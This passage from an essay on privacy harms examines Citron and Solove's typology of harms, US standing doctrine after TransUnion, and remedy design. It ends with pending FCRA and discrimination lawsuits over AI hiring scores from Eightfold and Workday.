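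- **Chilling effects** put people off lawful activities such as speaking, reading or joining a group. When news broke that the dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, some users said they would stop disclosing it on any dating app. The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that a merely "subjective" chill is not enough to sue over.

Most of the dispute is about thwarted expectations and lack of control. In *Smith v. Chase Manhattan Bank* (2002), the bank had sold customers' data in violation of its privacy policy. A New York court found no harm because the customers had only received offers that they "were free to decline".

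James Cooper and Joshua Wright defended a similar position in a 2018 book chapter about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which treats broken privacy promises as deceptive. They imagined a smart oven whose app improperly shares data about how people use it. The owners did not expect this, but Cooper and Wright argued that an unexpected use of data is not always harmful, and that the market or the legal system may deal with it anyway. They concluded that an agency that intervenes based on consumers' expectations instead of harm will do so too often.

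Citron and Solove reply that the market cannot fix the problem if buyers are wrong about what the app does. People who don't know where their data goes, or what someone might do with it later, can't weigh the oven's risks against its benefits. This is a good answer to the point about markets, but it does not show that each owner is worse off because a stranger knows when she bakes, which Citron and Solove's own definition of harm requires.

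Their better argument comes from building contracts. A homeowner who specifies a particular finish can sometimes recover the cost of having it done properly, even if it adds little to the price of the house. In a 1981 New York case, the court awarded $90,000 for work a contractor had left unfinished, although this reduced the property's value by only $3,000. If a preference about a building is worth protecting for its own sake, a preference about data could be too. Not all of their examples support this. They quote Judge Benjamin Cardozo's remark in *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921) that builders have no general license to substitute materials they consider "just as good", but in that case Cardozo limited the owner to the difference in value, which was close to nothing.

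*Braitberg v. Charter Communications* (2016) shows how courts respond to a loss of control. A federal statute requires cable companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and customers sued Charter for keeping theirs. The Eighth Circuit denied them standing because merely keeping the data created no "material risk of harm". The Seventh Circuit reached the same result in a suit against Time Warner Cable, as did a trial court when people sued Google for storing their biometric data without consent.

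Citron and Solove answer that a company can use stored data for any purpose, for as long as it likes. They also cite *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), in which an English court stopped a man from publishing a catalog that described Queen Victoria and Prince Albert's private etchings. The etchings showed nothing scandalous, so Citron and Solove think the injury must have been the couple's loss of control over who learned about the pictures. But the defendant in that case was about to publish, whereas Charter had only failed to delete data. *Prince Albert* therefore supports a right to control how information circulates better than it supports a right to have it erased, and the Court drew the same distinction in *TransUnion* by emphasizing disclosure.

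### Do the categories hold up?

An earlier draft of the article had 14 types of harm. A review on Jotwell listed them and remarked that some readers might doubt they were all distinct. Solove wrote on his blog that people had found the scheme unwieldy, with too many categories that seemed to overlap, so he and Citron reduced it to seven main types with subtypes. The published article no longer has separate categories for data quality and "vulnerability". It discusses inaccurate records under reputational harm and treats risk as something that can accompany many kinds of harm.

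Some of the categories still overlap. Citron and Solove describe doxing as both a physical risk and a psychological harm, and they treat discrimination as both a type of harm and an extra dimension of other harms. Thwarted expectations and lack of control are particularly hard to tell apart. The distinction is supposed to depend on whether people expected their data to be treated a certain way or merely had a statutory right to that treatment. Yet Citron and Solove classify *Eichenberger v. ESPN* (2017) under thwarted expectations, even though the Ninth Circuit relied on a statute and on a person's "control of information". The overlap matters little to a judge who only has to decide whether there is some harm, but it could lead a jury calculating damages to compensate the same injury twice.

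Chapman and colleagues tested the scheme against ordinary people's experience. In January 2025 they recruited 164 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. The sample was balanced by gender and representative by income. Participants read definitions of the 16 problems in Solove's taxonomy, said which they had experienced online, and described up to three of those, chosen at random. After excluding hypothetical answers, the team had 369 reports from 151 people. Two researchers then coded each report for the harms it described, and could assign more than one.

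| Harm | Reports | Share of 369 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of psychological safety (new category) | 185 | 50% |
| Autonomy | 138 | 37% |
| Psychological | 64 | 17% |
| Reputational | 42 | 11% |
| Relationship | 12 | 3% |
| Economic | 2 | 0.5% |
| Physical | 1 | 0.3% |
| Discrimination | 1 | 0.3% |

The researchers found that people described the types of harm much as Citron and Solove had defined them. But half the reports included a harm that the researchers thought the typology left out, which they called a loss of psychological safety. It includes fear of a future loss, lasting suspicion of technology, feeling generally unsafe, and a feeling of missing out. After several breaches, one participant had changed their phone number and Social Security number and moved house.

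Most of these reports would fit Citron and Solove's definition of emotional distress, which includes fear and "various degrees of anxiety". The new category also includes time and effort spent repairing the damage, which Citron and Solove discuss as an economic harm. This partly explains why the study found only two economic harms. The autonomy figures are more significant because courts often reject these harms. Lack of control appeared in 25 percent of reports and thwarted expectations in 20 percent.

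The percentages do not show how common each harm is in the population, because the sample was not nationally representative and the survey prompted people with a fixed list of problems. They are least reliable for discrimination, because a rejected job applicant seldom learns what data the employer used and so would have nothing to report.

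## When should a person have to prove harm, and what does that mean for automated systems?

In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove also argue that a court should first ask what a privacy lawsuit is for, and should require plaintiffs to prove one of the seven harms only if they are seeking compensation.

### Matching the remedy to the goal

Citron and Solove identify three goals of privacy enforcement. Compensation makes up for a loss, so the plaintiff has to prove the loss. Deterrence discourages the defendant and other companies from breaking the law, so a court should set whatever sum will discourage them, regardless of how much the plaintiff lost. Equity puts things right when compensation would not, for example by ordering a company to stop a practice. For equity, the plaintiff should only have to show a problem that a court can fix or reduce.

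American law often uses compensation to pursue all of these goals. Citron and Solove liken this to hammering in a nail with a wrench, which can work, but not well. A victim's loss may be too small to worry a large company, whose insurer may pay it anyway.

Under Citron and Solove's proposal, a company that broke a contractual privacy promise would have to keep it and pay the customer's legal fees, plus a modest sum for the trouble of suing. Where a statute contains a private right of action, courts would not add their own requirement to prove harm.

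The case for letting unharmed people sue depends largely on how little government agencies can do. In one year the Federal Communications Commission received 47,704 complaints under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and issued 23 citations. The Act therefore lets recipients of illegal calls sue for $500 per violation, or $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Citron and Solove quote a Seventh Circuit opinion that describes statutory damages as a "bounty system". But according to the same passage, the bounty must reward someone for redressing "an injury of some sort", even if the injury is not their own, so the passage supports less than Citron and Solove are asking for.

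### When courts ask for harm anyway

In *Doe v. Chao*, the Department of Labor disclosed the Social Security numbers of people claiming benefits for black lung disease. The lead plaintiff said he was "greatly concerned and worried", but he could not collect the Privacy Act's minimum payment because he could not prove actual damages. Yet a guaranteed minimum is most useful to people who cannot prove a loss.

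In *FAA v. Cooper*, the Supreme Court ruled out Privacy Act claims based on distress alone. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in dissent that Congress had written the Act to protect people from "embarrassment" and "inconvenience", among other things. She wrote that after the ruling, an agency could deliberately neglect its safeguards against embarrassing people and nobody could successfully sue. Citron and Solove say that the Act now produces few enforcement actions.

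But in both cases the Supreme Court was interpreting "actual damages", a phrase Congress had put in the Act. To show that judges invent harm requirements, Citron and Solove need a statute without such words, and they offer *Senne v. Village of Palatine* (2015). The village printed drivers' height and weight on parking tickets. The Seventh Circuit weighed the usefulness of this information against its potential harm, although the federal law on drivers' records does not mention harm. But the court also observed that under that law the danger of a crime cannot outweigh a permitted use of the data. If the law permitted the village's use, considering harm could only have helped the plaintiff.

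*Stoops v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2016) is a clearer example. Melody Stoops bought 35 cell phones to catch companies making illegal telemarketing calls and sue them. A federal trial court in Pennsylvania dismissed her case because calls she had hoped to receive did not invade her privacy. Citron and Solove reply that she suffered a harm whatever her motives, and that harm should not matter here in any case.

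The first reply is hard to accept, because a call hardly disturbs someone who bought the phone to receive calls. The second is more persuasive. The caller did not know who would answer, and paying Stoops $500 gives it the same reason to stop as paying anyone else.

The Illinois Supreme Court came close to this view in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), when it held that people can sue over a violation of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without alleging any further injury. The judges saw the threat of lawsuits as a way to make companies "prevent problems before they occur and cannot be undone". A federal trial court had dismissed the suit against Google under the same Act the year before, so a person's chances can depend on which court hears the case.

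### A small harm to a million people

Class actions create a different problem because they might bankrupt a company for the sake of a modest payment to each victim. If a hypothetical breach affected a million people, giving each of them the $240 of credit monitoring from *Risk and Anxiety* would cost the company $240 million.

Citron and Solove think this makes judges reluctant to find harm at all. In 2018 they proposed that courts recognize the harm and adjust the remedy. In 2022 they went further, proposing that if a class is large and each loss is small, a court could give up on compensation and choose a sum that deters. That sum might be less than the total loss, so that the company survives and keeps offering useful services, or more, if the total loss is too small to change the company's behavior.

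Citron and Solove call many class actions the equivalent of a "shake down" in which companies pay the lawyers to go away. To prevent unnecessary suits, they suggest that legislatures could let a court dismiss a suit that seeks only deterrence if a regulator has already enforced the law effectively.

This avoids multiplying $240 by a million, but it leaves judges without a way to choose the sum. The usual economic method is to divide the harm caused by the chance that the violator will have to pay. If the company in the example expected to escape half the time, the right penalty would be $480 million, twice the amount that worried the judge. The method also makes harm relevant again, but as an estimate for the whole class rather than something each person must prove.

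With statutory damages, the judge doesn't have to make this calculation, but the total also grows with the number of claimants. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets them at $100 to $1,000 per consumer for a willful violation, so a million consumers could claim between $100 million and $1 billion.

### Was *TransUnion* wrong?

Most of this proposal cannot take effect in federal court unless the Supreme Court changes its mind. Since *TransUnion*, a person who seeks damages must show a concrete harm, even if the damages are meant to deter. Citron and Solove acknowledge that they are asking for a "rather substantial change" in the law.

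Justice Kavanaugh defended the harm requirement as part of the separation of powers. He reasoned that courts exist to resolve real disputes between the parties, and do not supervise companies' general obedience to the law. The executive branch should decide how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers, because it is accountable to the public in a way that private plaintiffs and their lawyers are not. If Congress could let unharmed people sue, it would be giving them part of the executive's job. This reasoning directly challenges the idea of using private lawsuits for deterrence.

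In *Standing and Privacy Harms*, Solove and Citron argue that the requirement to prove harm is recent. Before the 1970s, courts generally asked whether the plaintiff had a legal right at stake. The Supreme Court introduced "injury in fact" in 1970, apparently to give plaintiffs another way into court, and only later used it to limit who could sue.

Justice Thomas noted in his dissent that a landowner in the founding era could sue a trespasser without showing any damage, and that the first Congress let copyright holders sue without proving that they had lost money. He contrasted these private rights with duties owed to the whole community, such as the duty not to overgraze public land, where a plaintiff did have to show damage. The FCRA required TransUnion to take care with each person's own file, so he concluded that every class member could sue.

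Thomas's distinction is a good answer to Kavanaugh on the FCRA, because someone enforcing her own right is not doing the government's job. It gives less support to the deterrence theory. Thomas would let people sue because the defendant wronged them personally, while Citron and Solove praise Stoops for doing what enforcement agencies had not done. Many plaintiffs fit both descriptions, but the historical evidence supports only suits based on a personal wrong.

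Solove and Citron also accuse the Court of taking power from Congress. When Congress passed the FCRA in 1970, it sharply limited people's ability to sue credit agencies under state defamation and privacy law, and gave them a federal right to sue in exchange. People who cannot show concrete harm have now lost both. In *Privacy Harms*, Solove and Citron call this a gift to defendants. They add that these plaintiffs have "nowhere to pursue their cases", which is an exaggeration because, as Thomas noted, state courts might still hear the federal claim.

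Their last objection is to the Court's test, which compares new harms with traditional ones. The Court counts two of the privacy torts as traditional, but they grew out of an article that Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published in 1890, and no court accepted one for more than a decade afterward. Solove and Citron also point out that a person can commit intrusion without disclosing anything, and ask why the Court insisted on disclosure in *TransUnion*. The Court probably did so because TransUnion had made a false statement about people rather than spied on them, so defamation was the closer comparison.

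Paul Schwartz, a law professor at Berkeley, extends the criticism to privacy legislation in general. Privacy statutes usually rely on a set of rules called Fair Information Practices, which include telling people about data collection and letting them see and correct their records. In *Privacy Standing* (2024), he argues that legislators adopted these rules because older law did not cover computerized records. If judges enforce only the rules that resemble older law, they defeat the purpose of the new ones. He rejects the comparison with an insulting letter left in a drawer, because the FCRA regulates how credit agencies collect and store data as well as how they send it out.

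Schwartz also cites *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which involved "testers", people who ask about housing to detect discrimination. The Supreme Court let testers sue over false information about available apartments, whether or not they planned to rent one. That is hard to reconcile with the treatment of the *TransUnion* class members who received incomplete mailings, although a lie about an apartment is arguably worse than a notice in the wrong format. Schwartz has written books and articles with Solove and thanks both Solove and Citron for their comments, so he is not a neutral judge of this debate.

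### A job applicant with a hidden score

The two articles say little about automated decisions. *Privacy Harms* mentions that an employer might use an outside service to score candidates, and that rejected applicants could not know whether the service had relied on intimate facts such as infertility. It does not explain how such an applicant would sue. Solove later argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025) that AI mostly worsens and combines existing privacy problems, which suggests that the seven types of harm are a reasonable place to start.

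Suppose a scoring service wrongly infers that a woman often changes jobs. It gives her a low score, two out of five, and an employer rejects her. Her most obvious harm is economic, but to prove it she would have to show that she would otherwise have got the job. She might also claim reputational harm, because the service told the employer something false about her. That resembles the claim that succeeded for 1,853 people in *TransUnion*, although a score with no explanation looks more like an opinion than a false statement. If the software marks down women in general, she also has a discrimination claim.

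An autonomy claim for failure to inform may suit her best, because it depends on losing the chance to respond rather than on losing the job. Two appeals court decisions from 2018 show how such a claim might fare. In *Robertson v. Allied Solutions*, an employer obtained a background check on an applicant without giving her the copy or the summary of her rights that the FCRA requires. The Seventh Circuit held that this harmed the applicant even if the report was accurate, since she might have put the facts "in a better light".

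The Third Circuit agreed about the missing reports in *Long v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, a case brought by applicants with drug convictions. But it rejected their claim about the missing summary of rights because they had known their rights well enough to sue on time. Citron and Solove object that nobody could enforce the duty to provide the summary under this rule, because people who do not know their rights will not sue, and suing would show that a person knew them.

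The ruling on the mailings in *TransUnion* strengthens this second part of *Long*. The claim about the reports probably still holds after *TransUnion*, because the applicants in *Long* and *Robertson* lost a chance to explain themselves to an employer that was actually making a decision about them.

If a scoring service keeps a damaging profile of the applicant that no employer ever sees, she is in the same position as the 6,332 people who lost in *TransUnion*. If an employer instead runs its own software and rejects her because of the result, the comparison with defamation fails, because nobody outside the company has seen the score. But she has lost an opportunity, so her harm is no longer just a risk. Her difficulty then is with the FCRA, which mainly regulates reports that one organization supplies to another.

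The applicant also has to find out that the score exists. The *Clapper* plaintiffs had a similar problem with secret surveillance. Less than four months after they lost, leaks by Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed widespread surveillance under the law they had challenged. An applicant who receives a standard rejection email has even less evidence than those plaintiffs had when they sued.

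### The lawsuit against Eightfold

A current case tests whether the FCRA applies to such scores. Eightfold AI sells software that ranks job candidates, and its customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer. On January 20, 2026, two job seekers filed a class action against it in a California state court. They allege that it collects data about people from sources such as social media and sells employers "hidden" reports that applicants cannot correct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

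According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the software predicts how well a candidate will fit a job and applies labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads the application. Their central argument, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), is that the resulting "Match Score" is a "consumer report" under the FCRA. If it is, applicants would have the right to see and dispute it.

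Kistler, one of the plaintiffs, described the problem to the New York Times in terms very close to failure to inform: "They're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue." LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026) quotes the interview.

The case has since moved to federal court in California, where Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it in April 2026. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it only makes software that employers build into their own systems to analyze information that applicants provide. On this view, the score stays within the employer's systems. The plaintiffs' allegation about social media matters because data that Eightfold gathered there would not have come from the application. The theory was still untested on October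 1, 2026, when Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) listed the case among those that could settle how far AI vendors are liable.

Harm could still become an issue. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind this court, denied standing in 2018 to an applicant whom the employer would have rejected anyway. Eightfold could similarly argue that its scores made no difference to these plaintiffs. Winning that argument might gain it little, because a federal court that finds no standing in a case that began in state court normally sends it back. If the plaintiffs win on the FCRA, the multiplication problem returns, since a service used by large employers may have scored millions of people.

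Applicants have made more progress with discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected job applicants sued Workday, which makes widely used hiring software, alleging that its screening tools were biased. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state. This fits Citron and Solove's view that civil rights law is better equipped than tort law to handle discrimination harms. Discrimination law would not help an applicant whose score was wrong for reasons unrelated to race, age, disability or another protected trait. She would need a claim like the FCRA one against Eightfold.
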